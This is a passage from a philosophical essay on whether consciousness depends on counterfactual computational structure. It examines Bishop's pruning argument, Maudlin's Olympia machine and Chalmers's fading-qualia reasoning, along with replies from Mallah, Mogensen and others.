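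The 2004 version drops the damaged camera link. Bishop renames the robots and adds a converse case, in which someone gives a robot extra, nonsensical code that it could never run on the given input. He argues that if deleting unused structure could change the robot's experience, so could adding this nonsense.

An opponent can reject that inference. Suppose someone adds a sixth state to the five-state controller, and the controller would enter it only if its camera detected ultraviolet light. The controller would respond to red, green and no square as before, so it would still meet the counterfactual requirement for the original table. Reversing the pruning would instead mean giving R2 back the branches that R1 had. Someone who accepts the requirement for experience has to say that this could turn a robot that experiences nothing into one that sees red, even though it would behave the same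 way in front of the red square. That claim is much harder to accept than the one about nonsense, and Bishop would have done better to press it.

Two papers from 2009 base the argument on a different principle, from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Maudlin proposed that two physical systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period. He called this the supervenience thesis, but *activity thesis* is more exact, because it ties experience to what a system does and not to everything physical about it. Maudlin illustrates the thesis with an inert object placed near a conscious system. If the object does not causally interact with the system, it can hardly add or remove an experience.

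Bishop now says that his original reply to Chalmers followed from Maudlin's thesis, although none of the papers from 2002 and 2004 lists Maudlin in its references. In *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, Bartlett (2012) summarizes Maudlin and Bishop as both arguing that the counterfactual requirement conflicts with the "very intuitive" thesis that experience supervenes on physical activity.

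The activity thesis improves the argument by giving a reason for the third premise, which Bishop had earlier defended on the grounds that denying it would be odd. If experience depends only on physical activity, and pruning leaves a robot's physical activity exactly as it was, then pruning leaves its experience as it was. But Bishop now needs pruning to preserve the physical activity itself, and an identical trace of computational states doesn't guarantee that.

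Chrisley had already attacked this point in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a 2006 talk in Tucson, objecting that the robots in the series differ physically as well as in their programs. Bishop responds by imagining two compilers that use *partial evaluation*, working out in advance whatever depends only on data already known. Both are given the information that the robot will be looking at a large red square. Compiler A deletes the unused paths along with the tests that lead to them. Compiler B deletes the unused paths but keeps the tests, so the robot still checks the colour even though only one outcome has instructions attached.

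Compiler A would turn the five-state controller into the version in the last column of the table. Compiler B would still have Look and Check read the camera, but it would fill in only the entries for red.

Bishop concedes that with compiler A the computer executes different instructions, so both Chrisley and Chalmers can claim that the argument fails. With compiler B, he says, it executes the same instructions as the unpruned robot, its physical activity is the same, and Maudlin's thesis applies. He accepts in a footnote that both compilers need all the input in advance, which is possible in a virtual world but not for a robot in the real one, so the argument "strictly no longer holds" against a real robot. Bishop doubts that this helps computationalists, because the real robot's experiences would then depend on its interactions with its surroundings and not on computation alone. Still, the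 argument began in 2002 with a mobile robot and its camera, and by 2009 it applies only to a program running in a simulated room.

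## Does removing an unused branch leave every physical event unchanged?

Removing an unused branch usually changes some physical events. When Bishop deletes a branch the robot never took, he also removes the test that chose between the branches, which the original robot carried out during its run.

In Bishop's example, the program goes from A to B only if the input is greater than 0. To do this, an ordinary processor fetches the input from memory, compares it with 0, records the result, and jumps to the instructions for B if the input was greater. After pruning, only the jump is left. The run is still the same series of As and Bs, but the processor carries out fewer steps.

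A run can therefore stay the same at one level and change at another. Its *computational activity* is the series of states in the trace. Its *physical activity* consists of the currents, charges and movements that take the machine through those states. Pruning preserves the computational activity by design, but Bishop's 2009 version of the argument requires it to preserve the physical activity. Removing the test may even change the computational activity. R1 copies the organisation of a brain in fine detail, and at that level the comparison with 0 could be one of the states R1 goes through. If so, the traces of R1 and R2 would differ.

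Compiler B, which deletes the unused paths but keeps the tests, removes most of this difference. Some remains because even unused instructions take part in physical events on a real computer. The main memory of most computers stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away, so a circuit has to renew it many times a second, even if the program never uses that bit. Many processors also predict the result of a test and start work on the instructions along the predicted path. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, so a processor may partly execute a branch that the program never takes. These events seem unlikely to affect an experience, but Bishop claims that the physical activity is the same, and they make it slightly different.

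### Parts that serve several branches

Different branches can use the same physical part. Suppose that in one run, Turing's wheel brakes in q3 but never in q1 or q2. If the brake is a pad that presses on the rim, the same pad would stop the wheel in all three positions, so removing it to eliminate the unused braking would also eliminate the braking the run needs. If the brake is a pin that drops into one of three holes, someone can fill the two unused holes with wax. Both wheels have the same transition table, so we can't tell from the table whether an unused branch can be removed without affecting the run.

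Brains and ordinary chips are more like the wheel with the pad. One adding circuit may serve every addition in a program, on used and unused branches alike. Bishop can still answer this objection. Computationalism holds that the hardware makes no difference to experience, so a computationalist can't insist on shared circuits, and Bishop may choose a robot with separate circuits for every branch. He needs only one robot whose experiences survive clean pruning to show that experience does not require the missing counterfactuals.

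This answer works less well for the combinatorial-state automata that Chalmers uses to describe minds. Each component of such a machine needs its own physical region, which operates whatever the other regions are doing, so Bishop cannot give each branch of the whole machine separate hardware. In an online reply to Bishop, Chalmers says it is "not at all obvious" how the gradual change would work in such an automaton, though he grants for the sake of argument that something like it is possible.

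In the ring of three switches, each switch takes the position its left-hand neighbour had. A three-step run that starts with "on, off, off" enters only three of the eight combinations, but the ring has no unused part to delete. Each switch follows a rule with two entries, one for a neighbour that was on and one for a neighbour that was off, and every switch uses both during the run. Turning the ring into a wind-up system would require disconnecting the switches and driving each one with its own timer, which would replace connections the run was using.

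The more neighbours a component has, the more of its rule can be pruned. A component with ten two-valued neighbours has 1,024 entries in its rule, and a run of 100 steps uses at most 100 of them. If each entry had its own circuit, Bishop could remove at least 924 circuits per component. The machine would then fail the counterfactual requirement, but its components would still respond to one another in the ways the run required, so it would not have become clockwork.

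### Klara and Olympia

Bishop starts with a complete machine and removes parts, so he has to show that each removal leaves everything else unchanged. Thirteen years earlier, in *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) instead started with a mechanism that can produce only one run, then added the rest of the program as machinery that stands still.

Maudlin's example is a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one location at a time, and changes its internal state according to a table. Suppose that running a particular program on a particular tape is enough for an experience, such as a toothache. Maudlin asks how little physical activity this requires, or in his words, what is "the laziest machine that can be conscious".

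He requires the machine's states to be physically meaningful and moving between them to involve physical activity. A rock on a table therefore does not change state just because someone calls "sitting there from 12:00 to 12:01" one state and "sitting there from 12:01 to 12:02" another. He also requires each location on the tape to be a distinct object whose content depends only on its own physical condition.

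The first machine, Klara, runs the program in the ordinary way. It can be made of anything, but Maudlin imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it and writes by filling the trough or opening its drain.

Maudlin then rearranges the troughs in two ways that don't affect the computation. He changes their order and gives Klara a map of the changes. He also lets one tape location consist of several troughs in different places, joined by pipes so that they fill and empty together. He can then set out the troughs in the exact order in which this run visits them. When the run returns to a location, Klara uses a connected trough further along the row, so she moves only from left to right.

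Since the whole run is known, a much simpler device can make the same changes to the tape. Maudlin uses an arm that carries a hose along the row of troughs. Where the run requires a trough to be emptied, the arm knocks against a raised rod attached to the drain plug. Where water must not go in, a barrier diverts it. The arm makes all the required changes in the right order, and it passes through one position for each step of the computation.

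The arm would do exactly the same whatever the troughs contained. At most it computes a constant function, meaning one that gives the same output for every input, and Maudlin thinks that it would make a mockery of computationalism if this were enough for a toothache. In Bishop's terms, the arm is a wind-up system. Maudlin turns it into a new machine, Olympia, by adding what it lacks:

1. Each trough gets a float, which a latch holds at the height that fits the water level the run will find there. The arm releases the latch as it arrives. On this run, no float moves.
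2. Beside each trough stands a complete copy of Klara, set to the state Klara would be in at that step. A block of wood between its gears keeps it from moving.
3. A chain connects the float to the block. If the water level had been different, the float would have risen or fallen and pulled out the block, and that copy of Klara would have continued the computation.
4. Another chain stops the arm as soon as any copy starts.

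If the steps run from 0 to N, Olympia needs N + 2 copies of Klara, one for each step and one more that takes over when the arm reaches the end. Maudlin counts Olympia as being in a certain state if a running copy of Klara is in that state or if the arm is passing the trough for that state. Under this definition, Olympia makes the right transitions for every possible tape and so meets the counterfactual requirement, although none of the copies moves on the original tape.

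### The conflict with the activity thesis

A computationalist who accepts the counterfactual requirement has to say that Olympia has a toothache and that the arm without the copies of Klara does not. But the same things happen in both cases. The arm travels, water flows and latches open. If the activity thesis is true, either both have the toothache or neither does.

The activity thesis is stronger than the claim that experience supervenes on the physical. The blocked copies of Klara are physical objects, so the weaker claim allows their presence to make a difference to experience. The activity thesis rules this out because nothing happens in them. Maudlin supports the thesis mainly by pointing out that experiences occur at definite times. In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein sums up the conflict: "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation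 supervenes on structure". Klein then offers computationalists a way to resolve it.

One reply is that removing the branch changes the counterfactuals and therefore changes the physical activity. Maudlin thinks this makes the activity thesis empty, because a follower of Descartes could just as easily say that every change in an immaterial mind is a change in physical activity. Maudlin also uses an example from Kevin Kelly, a pinball game in which a ball that starts at the same place and speed always takes the same path through the pins. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, it still takes that path, and a physicist would explain the path in the same way. Removing the pins changes the counterfactuals, because a ball pushed towards the gap would now go somewhere else, but it doesn't change the game's physical activity.

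Removing clockwork the size of many solar systems might seem likely to disturb the arm, so Maudlin also describes two much smaller changes. In one, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara so that it touches nothing. If a float pulled out the wooden block, the gears would now jam on the metal. In the other, the chains slowly rust over many runs until they would snap if anything pulled them. After either change, Olympia no longer satisfies the counterfactuals that the program requires. A computationalist who insists on those counterfactuals has to say that the toothache stops as soon as the chains become too weak, although nothing else in the run is different.

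Even a thin piece of metal exerts a minute gravitational pull on the arm. Putnam relied on such small influences to ensure that a rock never repeats a state. But if they counted as differences in activity, no two runs of any machine would be the same, and the activity thesis would apply to nothing. Computationalists also have little reason to object to ignoring them, since they hold that a hardware change that leaves the computation the same makes no difference to experience.

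The rusting chains give Bishop the case he needed, because they turn Olympia into a wind-up system without removing any event from the original run. Once all the chains are too weak, a different tape would move some of the floats and break their chains, but the arm would carry on as before. No event is lost from the original run because the arm still releases every latch. The test still takes place, but its result can no longer affect the rest of the machine. The chains can also rust one at a time, which makes the change as gradual as Bishop's.

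### Does the input have to do something?

The philosopher Eric Barnes (1991) objected that Olympia is not computing. In *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, he proposes that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of its computational activity, and Olympia fails this condition. On the original tape, the water in the troughs does not help move the arm. It only keeps the floats in place, so that no copy of Klara starts.

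This is a good objection to the arm, but the machine can be redesigned to meet it. The float in each trough could work a lever that sends the arm to the next trough. The lever would work when the water holds the float up if the trough is full in the original run, and when the float drops if the trough is empty in that run. A float in the opposite position would pull the chain to a copy of Klara, as before. The water now actively causes every step, but the copies still do nothing on the original tape. When their chains rust, Olympia loses its counterfactuals but keeps its physical activity, including the water's role.

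One could strengthen Barnes's condition by adding that the input must also be able to cause steps other than the ones it actually causes. That would rule out the machine with rusted chains, but only by bringing back the counterfactual requirement, which is the point in dispute. Without this addition, the condition rules out the robot Bishop described in 2002, which no longer tests its input, but not a robot that still tests its input and has lost only the branches it never takes.

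Maudlin's final position is close to Barnes's. He concludes that running a program cannot be enough for experience, but he allows that having the right computational structure may be necessary. If it is, he thinks the physical activity has to support the counterfactuals directly, and Olympia's activity does not.

In *Conscious Computations* (1993), Valerie Gray Hardcastle argues instead that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with a particular computation. She imagines a similar machine that multiplies numbers, where water levels represent the numbers and an empty tank represents zero. If one number in every pair it receives is zero, the arm only ever empties tanks. The equipment for multiplying other numbers goes unused, as the copies of Klara do. Maudlin's reasoning would then seem to rule out any computational theory of multiplication, which Hardcastle considers absurd.

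Hardcastle's solution is to distinguish multiplying two particular numbers, which depends only on what the machine does, from running a multiplication program, which also depends on what it would do with other numbers. She treats experience the same way. A system needs only the right current activity to be in a particular conscious state, but to be a conscious system it must also be capable of other conscious states on other inputs. On her view, the arm on its own therefore has the toothache, although it is not a conscious system. She accepts that if the wind briefly blew the leaves in her backyard into a copy of her brain state when she woke up, the leaves would have the experience too.

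This removes the conflict with the activity thesis, but it gives up the counterfactual requirement for experience, which is the requirement Bishop argues against. Hardcastle goes further than she needs to when she says that having a particular experience is nothing more than producing the right output for a given input. Two machines could produce the same output in completely different ways, and computationalists normally hold that the way matters. She also says that the arm does respond to input, because it empties a tank if a stopper sticks out and fills one that has no shield. But whoever built the machine placed the stoppers and shields for this particular run. The arm responds to them and not to the water, which is the actual data.

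Another weakness of the comparison with multiplication is that it begs the question. Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, makes this reply to a similar objection based on 6 × 7 = 42. Everyone agrees that the machine gets the right answer, but they disagree about whether an experience accompanies the process. The comparison helps only someone who already thinks that having an experience is a matter of carrying out the right computation.

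### Playing a recording back onto the machine

Muhlestein's example uses the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Each cell has light detectors, a logic unit and a lamp, and together the cells emulate the brain of a man called Woody, who reports smelling a rose. Muhlestein records the pattern of lights, resets the grid, and projects the recording onto it while the same computation runs again. Some of the projected light scatters into the neighbouring detectors, so a cell that is lit in the recording could no longer signal that it was dark. With a different input the computation would soon break down, but with the same input every detector gives the same reading as before.

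The grid no longer supports counterfactuals, though all its cells still work. Its physical activity is matched less exactly than Olympia's, because Muhlestein halves the light from the lamps and uses the projector to supply the rest, keeping the total brightness constant. He answers that photons of the same wavelength are identical and that each cell processes them as usual. This shows that the logic units do the same work, but the activity thesis requires somewhat more than that.

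Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, come closer with a computer simulation of five neurons. Green light activates both of the network's input nodes and makes all five neurons fire, whereas red or blue light activates one node and makes only one neuron fire. The researchers recorded each neuron's voltage under green light and played it back through a simulated *voltage clamp*, an amplifier that compares a neuron's voltage with a set value and injects current if the two differ. Under red light with the clamp on, the amplifier supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. Under green light the voltages already matched, so the amplifier injected nothing. The neurons still drove one another exactly as they would have without the clamp, but the clamp would have corrected any departure from the recorded voltages.

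This also suggests an answer to Chalmers's doubt about combinatorial-state automata. Someone could clamp the neurons one at a time, removing counterfactuals gradually while leaving every connection between the parts in use. The clamp has to keep measuring voltages, whereas the metal between Klara's gears does nothing. In living tissue, the researchers say, the clamp would also cancel the random noise of the moment and replace it with the noise in the recording, so it would have to inject current even when the light was green.

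### Can an inactive part still be in use?

A machine may be using a part in which nothing happens, though these examples assume it is not. In a circuit where 0 volts stands for "false", a wire that stays at 0 volts can carry the information that something is not the case. Suppose the five-state controller has one wire for red and another for green, and goes from Look to Check only if the red wire is live and the green wire is dead. With a red square in place, the green wire stays dead throughout the run, but the controller depends on its being dead every time it reaches Look.

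Every cell in the Game of Life has the same feature. A dark cell lights up if exactly three of its eight neighbours are lit. The five dark neighbours matter as much as the three lit ones, because if any of them had been lit, the cell would have stayed dark.

A dark cell can also be active. One variation Muhlestein suggests is cutting the power to every cell that never lights up during the run. The neighbouring cells would receive the same light as before, and the pattern would be the same. But while a dark cell has power, its detectors sample the light around it at every tick, and its logic unit computes that its lamp should stay off. Cutting the power stops this, so it changes the physical activity of the grid even though every lamp behaves as before.

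The chains in Olympia are inactive, but Maudlin accepts that they still carry information. An intact chain carries information about the trough to the copy of Klara, because it would have pulled out the block if the water level had been different. A rusted chain hangs just as slack but carries no information. So two systems with the same physical activity can process different information. Maudlin takes this as a reason to deny that experience depends on information processing. A computationalist can instead conclude that the intact chain was in use all along, and that weakening it removes something the toothache may depend on.

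If this is what being in use means, inactive parts are in use almost everywhere, which is a problem for the computationalist's conclusion. On a completely dark Game of Life grid, each cell stays dark because its neighbours are dark, and those neighbours stay dark for the same reason. Someone could trace a signal along any route through the grid, in any direction, although nothing is happening there. To pick out the routes that matter to a particular computation, we would have to ask what would have happened if certain cells had been lit. The same applies to the chain, which is in use only because of what it would have done.

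Absent signals therefore don't give computationalists a separate reason to think that idle parts affect experience. They do reveal an ambiguity in Bishop's third premise, that whatever a robot never uses makes no difference to its experiences. If an idle wire can count as used, the premise doesn't cover it, and pruning it may remove something that matters. Bishop has to count a part as unused whenever nothing happens in it during the run, and he then needs the activity thesis to explain why such parts make no difference.

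### Which deletions can the argument use?

A deletion is suitable if nothing happens in the deleted part during the run and everything that happens elsewhere stays the same. Bishop's original method fails because it removes the tests. Removing a shared brake pad fails because the run uses it, and cutting the power to dark cells fails because they were working. Compiler B's deletions would be suitable on a machine whose unused instructions were completely inert, but not quite on a real computer.

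Bishop could do better by keeping each test and changing only where the unused outcomes lead. The instruction "go to B if the input is greater than 0, otherwise go to C" would become "go to B if the input is greater than 0, otherwise also go to B". In Look, the five-state controller would still check for red, green and no square, but all three results would lead to Check. If the controller were built from levers, with a separate lever for each result, this would mean moving a few levers that nothing touches while the red square is in place. The final machine would go through the same states whatever its camera detected, so it would be a wind-up system in Bishop's sense, and none of the changes would have altered any event in the run.

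Rusting Olympia's chains also disables unused machinery without changing any physical event that occurs, and the voltage clamp comes close to doing this for a network whose parts act on one another. In these cases, anyone who thinks that pruning affects the experience has to attribute the effect to something that did not move. But the pruned robot still does far more than a cup of tea, because it reads its camera and compares the result at every branch point.

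## What happens to experience part-way through the pruning?

If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must disappear somewhere in the series of robots between them. Bishop asks what it would be like to be one of those robots, and he thinks people who accept the counterfactual requirement have no believable answer. He took the question from Chalmers, who used it to argue that a silicon brain would have the same experiences as one made of neurons.

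### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that Bishop used to specify R1. The principle ties experience to *functional organisation*, the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do.

Suppose Chalmers is wrong, and a robot with exactly the organisation of his brain experiences nothing because it is made of chips. We could get from Chalmers to the robot in small steps. A surgeon first replaces one neuron with a chip that does the same job, using converters to exchange electrical and chemical signals with the neurons around it. After replacing a neighbouring neuron, the surgeon can wire the two chips together and remove the converters between them. Eventually no neurons are left. The organisation stays the same throughout,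 so every system in the series says the same things and would do the same things in any situation.

Each of these systems is watching a basketball game and exclaiming at the bright red and yellow uniforms. The first has vivid experiences and the last, by hypothesis, has none. Chalmers sees only two ways experience could be lost between them.

Experience might vanish all at once when the surgeon replaces some particular neuron. The surgeon could then switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because the known laws of nature contain no such jumps, and because any threshold would be arbitrary. The surgeon could even work inside that neuron, so that replacing a few molecules would be enough to end the experience.

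Or experience might fade. Chalmers imagines Joe, a system halfway along the series. Joe sees tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels a throbbing headache as a mild twinge. But Joe has Chalmers's organisation, so he still raves about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. If belief is a matter of how a mind functions, he also believes what he says. Joe is rational but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks that rational, attentive subjects are generally right about their own experience, so he concludes that experience probably doesn't fade and that the robot at the end of the series has it too.

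Experience fades when someone falls asleep, but a drowsy person doesn't still believe they are wide awake. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that the way they form beliefs is faulty, whereas Joe reasons as well as Chalmers does. Searle had suggested that someone in Joe's position might realise he was going blind and be unable to say so, while his voice went on reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that this horrified realisation would have to show up in some brain process, and every part of Joe's brain is doing what it would have done anyway.

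He offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. People who think chips can't have experiences can keep their view, but they have to accept that a rational subject can be as badly mistaken as Joe, or that a single replacement can end an experience.

### Turning the argument against Chalmers

Bishop uses the same argument against the counterfactual requirement, with deletions in place of the surgeon's replacements and R2 in place of the silicon robot. In *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, Chrisley reads him as using versions of both parts of Chalmers's argument, about fading and about sudden disappearance. But Bishop relies on the fact that the deleted branches were never entered. He doesn't treat the two parts separately, and he never asks whether a half-pruned robot would be mistaken about its experience.

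This leaves out why Joe was a problem, which is that he is wrong about his own experience, whatever caused it to fade. If Bishop could show that a half-pruned robot would be wrong in the same way, he could argue against the counterfactual requirement without assuming that idle parts are irrelevant.

Pruning, unlike replacing neurons with chips, changes the organisation, because the organisation includes how each part would respond to inputs it never receives. Chalmers's principle applies only to systems with the same organisation, so it implies neither that R2 has R1's experiences nor that the robots in between lack them. For example, a person who loses one neuron has a slightly different organisation but presumably still sees red.

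### What a half-pruned robot might experience

The counterfactual requirement doesn't settle where in the series the experience would end. Strictly speaking, the first deletion already stops the robot from implementing R1's program, because one entry in the table is now wrong. But the robot fully implements a slightly different program. After its first deletion, for example, the five-state controller perfectly implements a table in which a green square leads from Look to Check. Chalmers holds that some class of automata is enough for a mind, and the programs closest to R1's may well belong to that class. A computationalist has to say how far it extends, and there are at least five views of the robots in the middle:

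| View | What a half-pruned robot experiences |
|---|---|
| No change | Bright red, exactly as R1 does |
| Sudden loss | Bright red before the crucial deletion and nothing after it |
| Gradual fading | A paler red, or a smaller quantity of the same bright red |
| Loss part by part | Some parts of R1's experience, as vivid as before, without the others |
| No fact of the matter | Neither definitely R1's experience nor definitely nothing |

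If experience stays the same all the way to R2, nobody has to explain where it went. But computationalists must then give up the counterfactual requirement for experience, and with it their easy answer to the objection that their view would make even a cup of tea conscious.

If experience were lost suddenly, deleting a single never-entered state would end it. In a robot built from levers, someone could then make the experience come and go by moving a lever that nothing else touches.

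Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, question the assumption that an abrupt change needs an abrupt cause. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes their example, in which H stands for the vividness of an experience and L corresponds to the number of active neurons:

dH/dt = LH + H<sup>3</sup> − H<sup>5</sup>

The vividness, H, settles at a value where the equation's right-hand side is zero. L can be negative on the scale used here, and when it is just above −1/4, H can settle at about 0.7. Once L drops below −1/4, H can settle only at zero, so the vividness collapses. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a positive reason to think that experience obeys such an equation, and that H still passes through every value on its way to zero. Pruning adds a further problem because it can leave the number of active parts unchanged,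 so L would have to count intact branches, most of which are inactive.

Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, has a simpler defence of sudden loss. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing less hard each time, the writing becomes fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left. In the same way, the physical basis of an experience of bright red might deteriorate while the experience remained one of bright red until it stopped. Mogensen uses this to defend the idea that experience needs a biological brain, but a computationalist could compare the loss of branches to the writing becoming fainter. A half-pruned robot that reported bright red would then be correct. The computationalist would still have to accept that one last deletion took the experience from bright red to nothing.

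Gradual fading turns the half-pruned robot into something like Joe, who sees pink and reports bright red. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, suggests a way to avoid this mistake. He imagines a computer whose parts follow their rules only with a certain probability, but happen to follow them throughout a run. The less reliable the parts, the more the run looks like a coincidence and the less it looks like an execution of the program. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary for experience to stop at some exact level of reliability, so he proposes that its quantity decreases gradually while its quality stays the same. A run might produce 0.85 of an experience. If that experience is pain, Bostrom says there is less of it in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has it instead of two.

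Pruning also turns a machine that runs a program into one that merely matches a single run of it, so a half-pruned robot might have half an experience of bright red. Many people will find half an experience hard to understand. Mogensen adds a dilemma. If the experience keeps its quality at every step, the last system has it too. If it loses the quality only at the last step, the loss is still sudden. Bostrom could reply that what disappears at the last step is tiny, so its loss is much less strange than a vivid experience suddenly disappearing.

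The experience might instead disappear piece by piece. This conflicts with *holism*, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. The half-pruned robot differs from blind people, whose experiences have no visual part, because it is still processing a visual scene and the results still affect the rest of its program. According to Mogensen, a holist should therefore expect the robot to keep or lose the whole experience, not to lose only the red. Chalmers accepts holism with some reservations, so piecemeal loss would be an awkward answer for him.

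Mogensen's main proposal is that there may be no fact of the matter about whether Joe still has his original experience. Suppose that people replace a bronze statue of Aristotle bit by bit with gold. For a while it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, it may become unclear whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but he never has a faded one. No subject in the series is then definitely conscious and also mistaken about its experience. In the case of pruning, it would be unclear how much of R1's program a robot has to keep. This view requires borderline cases of experience itself, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen answers that evolution led from single cells to human beings in small steps, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life would be incredible.

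### Losing the belief along with the experience

Of these views, only fading in quality clearly gives Bishop a subject like Joe, and Chalmers denies that pruning would produce one. In his online reply, Chalmers points out that the argument about Joe depends on beliefs and other cognitive states staying intact. Pruning would gradually destroy these states as it turned the robot into a wind-up system, so there need never be a subject who reasons normally and is badly mistaken.

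This makes sense if beliefs depend partly on what their holder would do. Someone who believes that the square is red would say no if asked whether it was green, and would change their mind if it changed colour. R1 would do both. R2 would go on saying "red" whatever anyone asked or showed it, so on this account it doesn't believe that the square is red. A robot halfway through the pruning would have only some of the dispositions that make up the belief, so its belief would weaken along with its experience.

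The reply is consistent with what Chalmers says about Joe. Chalmers credits Joe with beliefs because Joe functions exactly as Chalmers does. A robot that functions differently may lack those beliefs.

Experience and functioning also decline together when someone falls asleep, but that person stops talking about the basketball game. A half-pruned robot still says everything that R1 would have said, and its loss of belief shows only in what it would have done in other circumstances. Bishop could therefore object that unused branches are no more relevant to what a robot believes now than to what it sees now. This objection is weaker for belief, because we ordinarily judge what people believe partly by how they would act. Someone who thinks a bridge is unsafe still believes it on days when they go nowhere near it.

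The half-pruned robot also could not notice that anything was missing. It can lose beliefs, but to think "the red is fading" it would have to enter a state that R1 never entered, and pruning adds no such state to the trace.

### An ordinary human, a blind human and a preprogrammed humanoid

Chalmers supports his reply by comparing an ordinary human, a blind human and a humanoid that someone has programmed in advance to go through one particular series of brain states. He thinks it most plausible that the first two are conscious and the third is not. Each corresponds to one of Bishop's robots:

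| Chalmers's case | Corresponding robot | Sensitive to light outside? | Would inner processes respond to other signals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | R1 | Yes | Yes |
| Blind human | R1 with a damaged camera link | No | Yes |
| Preprogrammed humanoid | R2 | No | No |

A blind person's brain would still respond differently to a different sound, memory or thought, while the humanoid's brain would do the same thing whatever happened. Chalmers thinks the last column is what matters, and damaging R1's camera link doesn't change that column.

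The comparison supports the verdict on R2 less than it seems to, because it relies on what we find plausible. Chalmers had earlier refused to trust similar judgements when they counted against his own view. Many people find it absurd that the population of China could have a group mind if its members were organised like the neurons in a brain. Chalmers replied that "Intuition is unreliable as a guide to empirical possibility", since it seems just as odd that neurons should produce experience.

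The humanoid may also seem unconscious because, if a timer puts each of its neurons into the next state, no neuron affects any other. Its brain states then resemble the pictures of a Turing machine on Chrisley's screen. R2's states do lead to one another, and R2 still reads its camera at every branch point if Bishop keeps the tests and changes only where their unused outcomes lead. Someone could therefore deny for this reason that the humanoid has experiences and still think that R2 has them.

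It is also hard to say where outside input ends and inner processing begins. Suppose an engineer freezes R1's image store, then the stage that detects colours, then the stage that identifies objects. A frozen stage sends the signals it would have sent anyway, but it would send them whatever input it received. After each change, all the later stages can still respond to different signals, and freezing the colour detector affects them no differently from freezing the camera. Chalmers accepts that a robot with a frozen image store can see red, but denies that a robot with every stage frozen can. On his view, the engineer must at some point freeze processing on which the experience depends.

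### Could the belief survive without the experience?

The engineer might stop there, with the visual stages frozen and the rest of the robot intact. Jacques Mallah, in *The partial brain thought experiment* (2009), bases his first objection to Chalmers's reply on a similar case. Mallah is a computationalist and rejects Bishop's conclusion, but he doesn't think Chalmers has refuted it. If the parts responsible for beliefs about experience are spared while other parts lose their counterfactuals, the robot still believes that it sees bright red. According to the counterfactual requirement, it may no longer see bright red, in which case it would be mistaken in much the same way as Joe.

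Chalmers has an answer that Mallah doesn't consider. Chalmers claims only that a rational system with *unimpaired* cognitive mechanisms can't be so badly wrong about its experience. Joe is unimpaired, because he would respond to every situation as Chalmers would. The robot with frozen visual stages would report red even if it were shown a green square, so it is closer to the patients who deny their blindness. But the impairment has no effect on this run, because every frozen stage passes on exactly the signals that a healthy one would have sent. The robot would therefore be wrong about its experience although nothing went wrong in the process that formed its belief, which is odder than ordinary blindness denial.

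In his *dancing-qualia* argument, Chalmers imagines installing a silicon copy of one of his brain circuits as a spare, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control. If the chips gave him a different experience, flipping the switch back and forth could change his experience of an apple from red to blue and back without his noticing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. A similar switch could disconnect and reconnect the idle branches in R1's visual stages. If the robot's experience of red depended on those branches, it would come and go while the robot watched the square with full attention and its belief centres intact, and the robot would report no change.

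Chalmers assumes that the spare circuit can't affect what he sees before anyone flips the switch. "I might as well have eaten it", he remarks. Bishop could say the same about an unused branch. But the two cases differ in functional organisation, which matters to Chalmers. Installing the spare leaves his unchanged, because it would do just what the neurons do, whereas disconnecting a branch changes how the robot would respond to other inputs.

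Mallah's second objection is that Chalmers's opponents could also use his reply. A dualist might hold that experience is something beyond the physical and that only neurons give rise to it. This dualist can say that replacing neurons with chips gradually destroys Joe's beliefs and preserves only his behaviour. Joe would then have no false beliefs about his experience, and Chalmers would have no argument that chips can support experience.

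Chalmers can distinguish the cases because chips preserve the functions on which he thinks beliefs depend, and pruning doesn't. But this won't persuade someone who thinks a genuine belief requires experience or living tissue. Chalmers says only a very strong form of dualism would allow beliefs to vary while functioning stayed the same, and Mallah's dualist may accept that description. The fading-qualia argument therefore depends on an assumption about what beliefs are, as well as on the claim that rational subjects are rarely mistaken about their experiences.

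### A brain with parts missing

Mallah answers Bishop by rejecting that claim. He asks us to imagine removing parts of a brain without replacing them, and supplying the remaining parts with exactly the signals they would have received. The remaining parts then work as they would have in the whole brain, although they would almost never receive such signals by chance.

As the brain shrinks, its experience can't stay the same, because in the end no brain is left. Mallah also thinks it implausible that the experience would vanish all at once, so it must become more and more partial. If someone removes the visual system but leaves the belief centres, the brain will believe that it is seeing when it is not. So a conscious system can be badly wrong about its experience, as Joe was supposed to be.

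He illustrates this with a person adding 23 and 45. The intact brain gets 68 and notes that it didn't need to carry a one. The partial brain lacks the parts that deal with the units, so it has only 2_ plus 4_ equals 6_ and the same thought about not carrying. It doesn't know that 3 plus 5 equals 8, or that anything is missing. Because it receives the signals that a completed sum would have produced, it believes the whole sum is done.

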